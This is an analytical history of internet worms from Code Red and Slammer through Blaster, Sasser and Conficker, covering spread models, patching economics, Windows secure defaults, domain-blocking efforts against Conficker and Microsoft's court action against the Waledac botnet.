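A simple model shows why patching has to come before an outbreak. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable machines and *i* the share of them that the worm has infected. Let *K* be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. In a short time *dt*, the *N* × *i* infected machines each find *K* × *dt* vulnerable ones. A share *i* of those already have the worm, so only the remaining 1 − *i* are new victims:

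*N* × *di* = *N* × *i* × *K* × (1 − *i*) × *dt*

Dividing both sides by *N* × *dt* gives:

*di*/*dt* = *K* × *i* × (1 − *i*)

While *i* is small, the number of infections grows exponentially. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect, which produces an S-shaped curve.

The value of *K* depends on how fast each infected machine sends probes and on how many vulnerable machines there are to hit. The Internet of the time had 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses, so a random probe found a vulnerable machine with probability *N*/2³². Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, write this as:

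*K* = *r* × *N* / 2³²

Here *r* is the number of probes one machine sends per hour. Each patched machine lowers *N* in the formula, which also helps the other machines by slowing the worm's spread.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the curve to the scans one organisation recorded on 19 July and found a *K* of about 1.8 per hour. The formula gives about 3.3 for 11 probes a second, but many infected machines were probably slower than that or switched off for part of the day.

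Starting from one infected machine, the time until the worm has infected a share *i* is:

*t* = [ln(*N* − 1) + ln(*i* / (1 − *i*))] / *K*

With 360,000 vulnerable machines and a *K* of 1.8, Code Red would take 7.1 hours to infect half of them and 8.3 hours to infect 90%. This agrees well with the real outbreak. CAIDA saw the new version start at about 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve passes the halfway point just before 17:00.

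Suppose the owners of half these machines had installed the patch beforehand. Both *N* and *K* would have fallen by half, and the worm would have taken 15.9 hours to infect 90% of the remaining 180,000. Code Red's timer would have stopped it after 14 hours, with about 112,000 machines infected, less than a third of the real number. Without the timer, it would have infected nearly every unpatched machine, but more slowly.

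An outbreak dies out early only if owners clean machines faster than the worm infects new ones. If they clean and patch a share *c* of the infected machines per hour, the number of infections at first grows at the rate *K* − *c*, so it shrinks only if *c* exceeds *K*. To stop Code Red this way, owners would have had to repair infected machines within 33 minutes on average, or within 67 minutes if half of all owners had patched in advance. In late July, CAIDA measured a repair rate of 1.5% a day, nearly 3,000 times slower than the 33-minute average requires.

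When the worm returned on 1 August, its spread gave a second estimate of how many owners had patched. Staniford and colleagues found that *K* had dropped to about 0.7, which would mean that owners had fixed more than half the machines. CAIDA's survey found that they had fixed only about 32%. The survey is probably more accurate, because it tested machines directly, and a worm that had lost more than half its possible victims could hardly have reached 275,000 of them in a day.

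### Why nobody could react to Slammer in time

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues put Slammer's *K* at about 7 per minute and its doubling time at 8.5 seconds, a figure that many later accounts repeat. But 8.5 seconds is 1/*K*, the time in which infections grow by a factor of about 2.7. In the model, infections double in ln 2/*K*, or about 6 seconds.

| Worm | Further machines patched beforehand | Vulnerable machines left | *K* | Time from one infection to 90% |
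|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | None | 360,000 | 1.8 per hour | 8.3 hours |
| Code Red | Half | 180,000 | 0.9 per hour | 15.9 hours |
| Slammer | None | 75,000 | 7 per minute | 1.9 minutes |
| Slammer | Half | 37,500 | 3.5 per minute | 3.6 minutes |
| Slammer | Nine in ten | 7,500 | 0.7 per minute | 16 minutes |

The real worm took longer than the model predicts, because after about three minutes its own traffic had filled many of the lines it needed. Even so, owners would have had to clean the average infected machine within 9 seconds to stop the outbreak, so patching during it could not have helped. If they had patched nine machines out of ten beforehand, the worm would still have reached most of the others within about a quarter of an hour, but it would have had only 7,500 machines to infect instead of 75,000.

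The official response was much slower than the worm's spread. The FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, which was supposed to warn the public of such attacks, issued its first advisory 13 hours after the outbreak began. A White House official said the center did not have the right people on duty that weekend.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly an automatic defence would have to work if every network on the Internet could recognise and drop a worm's packets. Against a worm like Code Red, the filters had to start within two hours to keep infections to 1% after a day. For a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second, which gives a *K* of about 5 per minute, the limit was roughly two minutes. When only three quarters of internet providers' customers filtered traffic on their networks, Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines.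 Filtering by the 40 best-connected providers worked better, keeping infections below 5%.

### What filtering achieved

Network operators controlled Slammer's traffic by blocking a single port, a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive incoming data. All of Slammer's packets went to port 1434, which few important services used across the Internet, so operators could discard everything sent there and lose almost no legitimate traffic. Many had done so within an hour. This relieved the overloaded networks but saved hardly any machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all it could reach. A worm that stopped scanning after ten minutes could have stayed hidden on many of the machines it infected.

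Code Red was harder to filter because it used port 80, the port for ordinary web pages. Some internet providers did block it for a time. claffy's *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* (2001), sent to network operators two days before the worm returned, pointed out that a machine cut off this way could not download the patch.

### The search for the authors

The FBI and the Secret Service both looked for Code Red's author. *G-men hunt for Code Red's source* (Jackson, 2001) reported that they had no suspects at the end of July 2001. Investigators had caught other worm authors through nicknames, talkative friends and personal websites, but found no such leads in this case.

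The mistake in Code Red's first version provided one clue to its origin. Every copy attacked the same addresses in the same order, so the CAIDA researchers could work out which addresses the worm would try. The first three machines that probed their telescope were not among those addresses, and Moore and colleagues concluded that the author had broken into these machines separately and planted the worm there. The machines appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China. But an attacker could have broken into all three from anywhere.

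Suspicion fell on China partly because Code Red replaced some web pages with the words "Hacked by Chinese". Rhodes told Congress in *Information Security* (2001) that the worm was believed to have started at a university in Guangdong. The CAIDA researchers found no evidence for or against Chinese hackers' involvement, and anyone could have written the message to mislead investigators.

Slammer left even fewer traces. Nobody has found the first infected machine, which might have let investigators trace the author's connection. In the model, one infected machine becomes about a thousand within the first minute, and the telescopes were too small to show which came first. Moore and colleagues found no signature, comments or hints of the author's native language in the code. Much of the code came from an exploit that somebody else had published. David Litchfield, who had discovered the flaw, admitted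 that Slammer resembled the sample code he had presented at a security conference in August 2002, but thought the sample had saved the author only about 20 minutes of work.

Unlike ILOVEYOU, neither worm sent anything to a server that investigators could trace, and neither needed any contact with its author after its release.

In November 2004, Czech police questioned Benny, a former member of the virus-writing group 29A, about Slammer and took his computers, according to Help Net Security's *Police Question Notorious Ex-Virus Writer And Confiscate Computers*. SC Media's *Is Benny heading for the Slammer?* reported that he denied being arrested. The antivirus company F-Secure did not believe he had written the worm. Its author was still unknown five years after the outbreak. *So, Who Wrote the Slammer Worm?* (Naraine, 2008) reported Litchfield's theory that two people had written it, because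 the code showed two distinct styles.

Slammer's author may have left out a signature for fear of the police, although the 376-byte program had little room for one. If so, the law made the author more careful but did not prevent the release.

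## Blaster, Sasser and the change to secure defaults in Windows

Code Red and Slammer could infect only machines that ran particular server or database software. Blaster, which appeared on 11 August 2003, attacked a service that ran on almost every recent Windows computer, including home PCs. Sasser attacked another such service in the spring of 2004. Microsoft responded by changing Windows' default settings so that a computer had some protection even if its owner did nothing.

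### How the two worms got in

Blaster exploited a buffer overflow in Remote Procedure Call, a Windows service that lets a program on one computer request an action from another. The service listened on port 135 and by default accepted requests from anywhere on the Internet. An infected machine tried 20 neighbouring addresses at a time. When one responded, it sent an exploit written for either Windows XP or Windows 2000. The exploit opened a back door, through which the infected machine made the new one download and run the worm. At first the number of infections doubled about every nine minutes.

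Microsoft had released a patch on 16 July, 26 days before the outbreak. The company held back the technical details, but this gained very little time. Errata Security (2013) recalls on its blog that a small team worked out the details within an hour and had a rough working exploit about three hours later. Another researcher published an exploit on 26 July, and Blaster's author copied code from it.

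Estimates of Blaster's size differ widely. A network telescope recorded about 106,000 infected addresses in the busiest 24 hours, while Microsoft reported that a removal tool had cleaned eight million computers in January 2004. The telescope probably missed many infections, since it recorded no infection attempts from most of the networks on the Internet. *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) attributes most of the infections to a different worm, Welchia, which someone released a week after Blaster to remove it and install the patch. Welchia's own traffic then disrupted networks.

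Paxson also noted that firewalls, which block unwanted connections, no longer helped. Companies usually had one between their network and the Internet, but an employee whose laptop was infected at home could carry it into the office, where nothing protected the other Windows machines from it.

Sasser used a buffer overflow in LSASS, the part of Windows that checks who may log in. It scanned random addresses on port 445, took control of vulnerable machines and made them download a copy, often crashing them. *Four Versions of Sasser Worm Spreading Chaos* (Bekker, 2004) reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, along with 13 others, on 13 April 2004. The worm appeared 17 days later, on 30 April. Few specialists were surprised. *New LSASS-based worm finally here (Sasser)* (Ryan, 2004), a message to a security mailing list, began "As expected".

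Slammer's victims had 185 days to install the patch. Six weeks before Sasser, a smaller worm called Witty arrived only one day after the flaw it used was announced. Owners who patched by hand every few months had little chance of installing a fix in time.

### Microsoft's response

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo entitled "Trustworthy computing". In the text printed by The Register, a British technology site, Gates wrote that when Microsoft had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security". He also wrote that products should emphasise security "right out of the box", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*. The Register was sceptical because Gates cited as a good example a change to Outlook that Microsoft had made only after years of email viruses. The change stopped harmful attachments from starting automatically.

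The memo did not change the copies of Windows already in use. XP had gone on sale three months earlier with its firewall and automatic update downloads switched off, as The Independent pointed out. Slammer and Blaster both appeared after the memo.

On 9 October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft (2003) announced better patch management and more security technology for Windows. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said that patches would now come out once a month, except in emergencies. According to InternetNews' *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*, he said customers felt they had to "drop everything and deploy every patch at all times". Microsoft settled on the second Tuesday of the month, which left administrators Monday to deal with whatever had broken over the weekend. Attackers also adapted to the schedule. They compare the patched files with the old ones to find the flaw, and administrators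 came to call the day after each release "Exploit Wednesday".

Microsoft also introduced an email filter called SmartScreen in 2003. Halstead and Righetti cite a company figure that the filter caught more than 90% of spam by 2004. That is weak evidence of how well it stopped worms, because a message from a friend's infected computer may not look like spam, and Mydoom and Netsky both spread widely by email in 2004.

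The largest change was Windows XP Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update released in August 2004. It switched on an improved firewall, added warnings about risky attachments, and set Windows to download and install patches automatically unless the owner opted out. Microsoft still had to encourage people to accept the automatic setting during installation. CRN's *Microsoft Boosts Security Efforts* reports that SP2 also added memory protection against buffer overflows.

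### Which step each measure blocks

| Measure | Step in a worm's spread that it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall on by default | Reaching the machine, because the worm's request never arrives at the flawed service | Email worms, and attacks on services the owner has opened to the network |
| Automatic updates | Getting in, because the patch removes the flaw | A worm that arrives before the patch |
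| Monthly releases | Getting in, because administrators can plan time to test and install patches | Attacks during the wait for the next release |
| Memory protection | Running the code, because the processor refuses to treat data as instructions | Attacks that reuse code already in memory; computers with older processors |
| Mail filters and attachment warnings | Delivery of an email worm, or the click that starts it | Worms that spread without email |

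Unlike a patch, the firewall could protect a machine from a flaw nobody had discovered yet. Every copy of XP already contained a simpler firewall, and Microsoft (2004) told customers during the Sasser outbreak that switching it on would generally protect them. Most of the XP machines that Sasser infected therefore had a defence installed that their owners had never turned on.

How many machines such measures must protect depends, as with Code Red, on how fast owners clean machines compared with how fast the worm infects new ones. Blaster's infections doubled in nine minutes, and after the peak they halved about every 12 hours as people cleaned up. The worm was therefore faster by a factor of

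12 hours / 9 minutes = 720 / 9 = 80

To make Blaster die out, defenders would have had to protect 79 of every 80 vulnerable machines, or almost 99%. Protecting 90% would have cut the number of victims to a tenth and made infections double every 90 minutes instead of every nine, but would not have stopped the outbreak.

If patches protected 90% of machines and firewalls blocked the worm on 90% of the rest, only 1% would remain vulnerable. But this calculation is optimistic, because SP2 delivered both defences at once, so a computer without one often lacked the other.

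### Where the 5% and 90% come from

Halstead and Righetti write that the new default raised the share of up-to-date XP users from 5% to 90%. They cite *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*, a study by Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues of how administrators deal with patches. That study cites *Planet Scale Software Updates*, a 2006 Microsoft technical report by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues. The report gives both numbers, but for different groups of computers.

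The 5% comes from about 70,000 addresses that downloaded SP2 from a single server in August 2004 and January 2005, mostly through manual requests. Fewer than 5% of these users already had the latest patches, and 60% were still running XP as first released. The 90% comes from January 2006, when Gkantsidis and colleagues studied about 300 million computers that regularly contacted Microsoft's update service. At most times, fewer than 10% of them needed a patch.

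Computers that check for updates every day tend to be up to date, and those with updates switched off would not appear in the second group. The 90% therefore overstates how many Windows machines were patched, and the size of the real increase is unknown.

*Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (Bekker, 2005) reports that Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies of SP2 by mid-2005, while analysts estimated that there were 371 million XP installations. Even if every copy went to a different machine, about four in ten XP computers still lacked the new defaults.

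Better evidence comes from Microsoft's malware removal tool. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that 79% of Blaster removals were on the original XP, 21% were on Service Pack 1 and almost none were on Service Pack 2 (SP2). If SP2 had made no difference, it should have accounted for roughly half of the removals. SP2 contained both the firewall and the patch, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. People who installed SP2 may also have been more careful, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

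Automatic updating was also fast. Two days after Microsoft released a security patch in January 2006, fewer than 20% of the computers in Gkantsidis and colleagues' data still needed it. Soon after Code Red's outbreak, by contrast, owners patched only about 1.5% of the infected machines a day. Some differences between countries remained under the new default. Among users who requested one June 2005 patch, about 90% in the United States and Japan had installed the previous version of the same file, compared with 50% to 70% in China and France.

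### Who bears the cost of not patching

Microsoft had been advising people to install patches for years, and some listened. Traffic to Windows Update roughly doubled after the April 2004 patches, and Netcraft's *Sasser Worm Spreading Through LSASS Exploit* suggested that repeated warnings had limited the worm's early impact. Sasser still infected between 500,000 and a million machines.

Some owners don't install updates because they don't know how important updates are. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which security experts rated updating among the most effective precautions, while ordinary users did not mention it. Owners who understand the risk may still have little to gain from updating, because many worms did little harm to the computers they infected and used them to attack others. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality.

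Take an owner for whom installing a patch means $10 worth of time and trouble. Without it he has a 5% chance of infection, which would cost him $50 to clean up and cost other people $1,000. These figures are invented, but the structure is realistic:

- **The owner's expected loss without the patch:** 0.05 × $50 = $2.50
- **Everyone's expected loss without the patch:** 0.05 × ($50 + $1,000) = $52.50

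The patch is well worth $10 to society but not to the computer's owner. Better advice would only confirm that he should not bother installing it. Criminal law does not change his incentives either, because the statutes punish people who release worms, not people whose neglected computers spread them.

An automatic update reduces the user's cost from $10 to almost nothing, and he would now have to make an effort to avoid the update. It therefore no longer matters much that he ignores the harm to others. One company can make this change for hundreds of millions of people, and Microsoft had a reason to do so that its customers lacked. Gates had warned in his memo that new features would not matter unless customers trusted the software.

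Administrators weigh patches differently, because a bad one can stop a business from working. In one survey that Jenkins and colleagues cite, 50 administrators estimated on average that 8.6% of patches failed. Automatic installation also spreads mistakes quickly. In 2018 Microsoft had to suspend a Windows 10 update that was deleting some users' documents.

### Machines the defaults missed

In October 2004 about half of all Windows PCs ran versions that could not use SP2, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (2004). Blaster and Sasser could not infect the oldest of these, such as Windows 98, but Windows 2000 was vulnerable to both and remained common in companies. In August 2005 Zotob spread mainly on these Windows 2000 machines, only five days after Microsoft released a patch. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian concluded that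 companies also needed to check the laptops their staff brought in from home.

Many businesses that could install SP2 chose to wait. The US government's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (CISA, 2004) recommended the update but warned that it might interfere with some programs. Microsoft let organisations block automatic delivery of SP2 until 12 April 2005. IT World Canada reported that shortly before that date, a survey of 251 North American companies found SP2 on fewer than 24% of their 136,000 PCs. Of the companies using XP, 40% had actively avoided the update and only 7% had actively adopted it, according to iTnews' *Three quarters of businesses shun SP2 update*.

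Testing patches before installing them is reasonable, but a worm may arrive during the delay. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, recommends installing patches within two weeks. A company that took the full two weeks would have installed the relevant patch three days before Sasser appeared, but only after Zotob had begun to spread.

Some machines became vulnerable again after their owners had fixed them. In late 2005 Microsoft's tool was still removing about 500 copies of Blaster a day. One of the company's managers thought these were mostly reinfections, on computers whose owners had reinstalled Windows from the original discs and so lost the patch.

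Old software remained common much later. In *Who's left behind?*, Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020) measured the versions of applications that contacted a large content delivery network (servers that many websites use to deliver their pages). On some platforms, up to 25% of requests came from software more than 100 days out of date.

Cheap connected devices are harder to protect than PCs. The cameras and routers that Mirai infected had factory-set passwords, an insecure default, and many such devices never receive an update. The externality is also worse, because a camera usually keeps working while it floods somebody else's website, so the buyer does not notice, and the manufacturer has already been paid. Since April 2024, British law has banned companies from selling consumer devices with shared default passwords and has required them to state how long they will provide security updates.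 It sets no minimum period, so a company can comply by promising updates for a very short time.

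## Conficker: containing a worm by blocking its domains

In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began to spread among PCs that Windows' new defaults had not reached. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran wrote in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that they had seen no worm dominate like this since Sasser in 2004. Conficker built a botnet whose machines checked for commands at domain names that changed every day. Defenders did not know who its creators were and could not clean millions of PCs, so they tried to take control of the domain names before the creators could use them.

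### From the patch to the last version

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released the patch ahead of its usual monthly date because attackers were already exploiting the flaw, another buffer overflow in a Windows service. Chinese hackers had reportedly been selling an exploit for $37.80 since September.

Conficker began spreading on the evening of 20 November, four weeks after the patch. A network telescope at SRI International, the Californian research institute where Porras and colleagues worked, normally detected about 3,000 infected machines an hour. By nine the next morning it was detecting 115,000 an hour.

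Computers that installed updates automatically were safe from the exploit. But the security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Some organisations had chosen not to update automatically, and many people with pirated copies of Windows avoided updates, fearing one would disable their software. The worm's second version could also spread to some patched computers by copying itself onto USB drives and trying more than 240 common passwords on shared folders.

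| Version | First seen | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Spread through the Windows flaw; 250 domain names a day under 5 endings, such as .com |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Also spread through USB drives and weak passwords; 250 names a day under 8 endings |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Could receive updates without contacting a domain |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 names a day under at least 110 endings from 1 April; infected machines could update each other |
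| E | 7 April 2009 | Installed fake antivirus software and a program that sent spam |

These are SRI's labels. Microsoft called version C "D", which is why the list seems to skip a letter.

### How infected machines found their orders

To avoid depending on one fixed command server, Conficker's authors used a domain generation algorithm, a procedure by which every infected machine works out the same list of names for itself. Porras and colleagues reconstructed the steps from the worm's code:

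1. The machine gets the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo, so it does not matter if its own clock is wrong.
2. It converts the date into a starting value for a random number generator. The same starting value always gives the same sequence of numbers, so all copies of a version get the same results on the same day.
3. It uses these numbers to choose between 5 and 11 letters and an ending. The result might be "qxmwrtz.info", to invent an example.
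4. It repeats this until it has 250 names.
5. It looks up the names in random order. Most do not exist, but if a server answers at one of them, the machine asks it for a file.
6. It runs the file only if the file carries the authors' digital signature.

Version A tried the domain names on its list every three hours and version B every two. Conficker's authors could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Infected machines accepted only instructions carrying the authors' signature, so anyone else who registered a name could watch the machines connect but could not give them orders. CAIDA described Conficker as a botnet commanded by whoever registered the names, which was true only when the authors registered them.

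The defenders had to block every name on each day's list, because the worm's authors needed only one. But once researchers had extracted the algorithm, they could calculate the lists for any future date.

### Registering the names first

The security company FireEye had tried this method against another botnet, Srizbi, in November 2008. FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to register the names. The attempt against Conficker began similarly. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day with its own money. On 28 January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names.

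ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and on 3 February its managers met in Atlanta with Microsoft, security researchers, the FBI and the registries. A registry keeps the list of all domain names under an ending such as .com. Three companies managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, so their cooperation covered every name that version A could generate. Version B also used .cn, and the Chinese registry agreed to block those names soon after a public holiday.

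The participants became known as the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, along with a $250,000 reward for information about the worm's authors. By then the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) is the fullest account of the work. The Rendon Group wrote it for the US Department of Homeland Security after interviewing 15 members. Researchers sent each registry its list of domain names, and the registry blocked them or registered them for the group. Members then had to check for names that already belonged to someone. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it so that millions of infected machines would not overload its website. The group sometimes shut down legitimate sites by mistake but restored them quickly.

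The effort depended on goodwill, since the group had no legal power over any registry. Later takedowns relied on court orders instead. Some national registries wanted a court order here too, and Piscitello points out that waiting even a day for one could leave that day's domain names unblocked.

### The authors' answer

Version C made the group's task much harder. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than 100 national registries as well as the general ones. The group had less than three weeks to contact all the registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with every national registry before, and some of its contact details were out of date.

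An infected machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so a single name would reach just 1% of machines. If the authors obtained *k* names for the same day, they would reach about this share:

1 − 0.99^*k*

The worm's authors would have needed 69 domain names to reach half the machines. But if the names were spread evenly over 110 endings, each registry was responsible for about 450 of them, and the chance that a machine would try at least one of those was 1 − 0.99^450, or about 99%. A single registry that refused to help could therefore have let the worm's authors reach almost every machine with version C in one day, if they registered all 450 of its names.

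The Rendon Group reports that every domain name for 1 April was blocked. It also says that a few national registries thought the request would break their countries' rules, which is hard to reconcile with a complete block. In any case, nothing happened that day, although newspapers and television had warned about the date for weeks.

By then the worm's authors had already sent an update to some infected machines. Some machines moved from version B to version C on 5 March, and more did so on 10 and 17 March, when the group failed to register domains on its list. Most of these failures were mistakes by volunteers who had other jobs. In all, nearly a million machines received version C.

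Those machines no longer needed domain names, because version C included a peer-to-peer system that let infected machines find one another and pass on signed files directly. On 7 April the worm's authors used it to distribute version E, which installed a spam program and scareware, software that uses false warnings to frighten people into buying a useless remedy. Version E deleted itself on 3 May, leaving version C behind, and the authors released nothing afterwards.

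### What the sinkholes counted

The group pointed many of the domain names to sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders to receive traffic that infected machines would otherwise send to their operator. The servers logged the address of each machine that connected and the time. These records covered most of the botnet, not just the sample that a network telescope captures.

Estimates of Conficker's size ranged from 3 million to 15 million computers, partly because some people counted every address ever seen and others counted only those active at the time. By late January 2009, SRI had recorded 4.7 million addresses with version A and 6.7 million with version B. In early February, fewer than 1 million with version A and fewer than 3 million with version B were active, and Porras and colleagues thought the figures in the press were probably too high.

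Changing addresses also inflated the totals, as they had with Code Red. The sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, far more than the number of infected machines. Shared addresses lowered the totals, because a whole office could appear as one victim. A year after the worm appeared, the Working Group put the number of computers with versions A and B at between 5 and 13 million.

### The group's own verdict

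The Conficker Working Group's members considered their greatest success to be keeping the worm's authors from controlling the botnet, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed agreed. They were judging their own work, but the outcome broadly supports them. The worm's authors reached about a million machines through version C, while several million machines infected with versions A and B received no further instructions.

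It is less clear how well the blocking would have withstood a more determined opponent. The Rendon Group found no sign that Conficker's creators tried to reach versions A and B again after April 2009, and some members of the Conficker Working Group thought that persistent attackers would eventually have found a domain the group had missed.

Members called the clean-up an "absolute failure". They had concentrated on blocking domain names and done little to get infected machines repaired, partly because some of them had expected patches and antivirus tools to take care of that. They also thought the failure to identify the worm's authors was serious, but considered it the police's responsibility. Several members told the Taipei Times (2009) that law enforcement had been slow to respond. Police agencies from several countries followed the group's mailing lists without formally contributing.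 One member was too harsh in describing the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", since the government had funded SRI's analysis of the worm.

### Six years of clean-up

Because Conficker's creators had abandoned the botnet, the sinkhole records show how quickly people repair infected machines when no attacker interferes. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries and test whether national anti-botnet programmes worked. In these programmes, internet providers tell customers that their computers are infected, and a website or call centre helps with the repair.

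To limit the effect of changing addresses, the researchers counted the average number of addresses seen per hour. That misses machines that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of how fast the numbers fell. They then divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers and fitted a curve to the result. Infections first rose in an S-shape, as Code Red's had, and peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. After that they fell by a roughly constant percentage:

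*b*(*t*) = *H* × e^(−*γ* × *t*)

Here *H* is the height of the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since the peak and *γ* is the rate of decline. In the median country *γ* was 0.009, so infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year. At that rate they take ln 2/0.009, or 77 weeks, to halve. Blaster infections had halved about every 12 hours after their peak, roughly a thousand times faster. Conficker was harder to notice because it used little of a computer's power, and harder to remove because it switched off Windows updates and blocked the websites of antivirus companies.

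Conficker infections declined no faster in countries with an anti-botnet programme, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, than in other countries. A statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.54, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time if the programmes had no effect. Only a handful of countries had a programme, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Germany's programme started in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker.

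Internet providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, since a computer that still has Conficker is open to other malware. They found that 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% when they compared the two day by day. Two North American providers warned their customers, but said some ignored repeated messages and others were soon reinfected.

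Software piracy and a country's general level of computer use and skills explained 78% of the differences between countries in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, the peak was about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommended installing security updates by default on every machine, including those with pirated software.

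Arrests cannot explain the decline either, because it had begun before police made the first arrests connected with Conficker, in mid-2011. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014.

### The Ukrainian investigation

Version A of Conficker shut itself down if it found a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and it avoided Ukrainian IP addresses when it looked for victims. Some analysts inferred that its creators lived in Ukraine and did not want to break the law there. Creators based elsewhere could have added these checks to mislead investigators, but other evidence also linked the worm to Ukraine.

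In June 2011 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) said it had helped the FBI break up a gang that had made $72 million from scareware. IT World Canada reported that officers had raided 19 locations and interviewed 16 people, who indicated that they had used Conficker to spread the software. KrebsOnSecurity was more cautious, reporting that the FBI would say only that there were "indications" that the gang had used a Conficker variant as one way to deliver its scareware. The SBU had also illustrated its announcement with a photograph of seized computers that it had already used for a different case in 2010.

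Conficker probably accounted for only a small part of the gang's income. The gang had about 960,000 victims, roughly the number of machines with version C. For Conficker to account for all of them, nearly every owner would have had to buy the fake antivirus program in the less than four weeks that version E offered it. The scheme had also been running since at least August 2008, three months before the worm appeared.

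American courts sentenced two men to four years each in prison over the scheme, Mikael Sallnert of Sweden in 2012 and Alexander Mihailovski of Belarus in 2017. Both had processed the gang's credit card payments, according to the Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison* and *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing 'Scareware' Scheme Sentenced* (2017). Neither announcement mentions Conficker. Police had arrested Sallnert in Denmark and Mihailovski in Austria, countries from which the United States could extradite them.

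### Was Conficker "too hot to use"?

The journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about Conficker, claims that the worm's creators gave up a botnet of millions of machines because they were afraid of the police. If so, Conficker would be a rare case of the law restraining people who already had a working worm. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, quotes an article Bowden published that year in The New York Times. Bowden had obtained a 2015 paper from a US government journal with a very small readership, and he said the paper made a strong case that criminals had written the worm.

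In the passages that Bekker quotes, however, Bowden himself concludes that Conficker became "simply, too hot to use", and none of them cites anything the worm's creators said. Bowden also writes that the worm had alarmed "cybersecurity experts worldwide", which is different from attracting the police, since a criminal with no fear of prison may still avoid experts who can take away his botnet. In an earlier interview, PBS's *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm*, Bowden said that the FBI might know who the creators were but had been unable to arrest them, and he described Ukraine's laws on malware as very liberal.

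The order of events does not fit the claim well. After Microsoft announced the Working Group and the reward, Conficker's authors released three more versions in less than eight weeks. The last came six days after press coverage peaked on 1 April. They may have become frightened later, but public attention had faded by May.

A simpler explanation for versions A and B is that the group had blocked the domain names those machines needed. This does not explain version C, because the worm's creators could still reach those machines through the peer-to-peer system and stopped using them anyway. Fear of arrest, the end of a deal with the scareware gang, or a failure to find another customer might explain that. Some members of the Working Group suspected that Conficker had always been a diversion from other malware.

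The Ukrainian checks in version A, if genuine, are more direct evidence that the worm's creators thought about the law. They suggest that the creators wanted to avoid trouble with the police at home but were willing to infect computers everywhere else.

Even if Bowden is right, fear affected only what Conficker's creators did with the botnet after the worm had spread around the world. In May 2009, after they had stopped releasing new versions, the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 computers a day.

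## Botnet takedowns by civil lawsuit and court order

The Conficker Working Group could block a domain only if a registry agreed to help. In February 2010 Microsoft compelled a registry to help by suing the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet in a federal court in Virginia. The court's order cut the operators off from most of the infected machines before they learned of the case.

### The case against Waledac

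The Waledac botnet sent spam, and some of the messages tricked recipients into installing Waledac. Cranton (2010), in *Cracking Down on Botnets*, put its capacity at more than 1.5 billion emails a day. Infected machines found their instructions through 277 domain names ending in .com. Most of the owners had registered them through Chinese companies, probably under false names. But VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, was based in Virginia, so a court there could give it orders no matter where the botnet's operators lived.

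Hiller (2015), in *Civil Cyber Conflict*, reconstructs the procedure from the court papers:

1. Microsoft sued "John Does 1–27", which stood for the unknown people behind the domain names, and asked the court to keep the case secret at first.
2. It requested an emergency restraining order without a hearing for the defendants. American courts allow this only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm. Microsoft argued that a warning would let the operators move the botnet and destroy evidence, and it cited a 1979 case about counterfeit Louis Vuitton goods.
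3. The judge agreed on 22 February and ordered VeriSign to lock the domains and take them offline, which took less than 48 hours.
4. Microsoft then notified the defendants by email, by fax, on a public website and through the Chinese justice ministry.
5. Nobody came to court, so in October the judge ruled for Microsoft by default and gave it the domains permanently.

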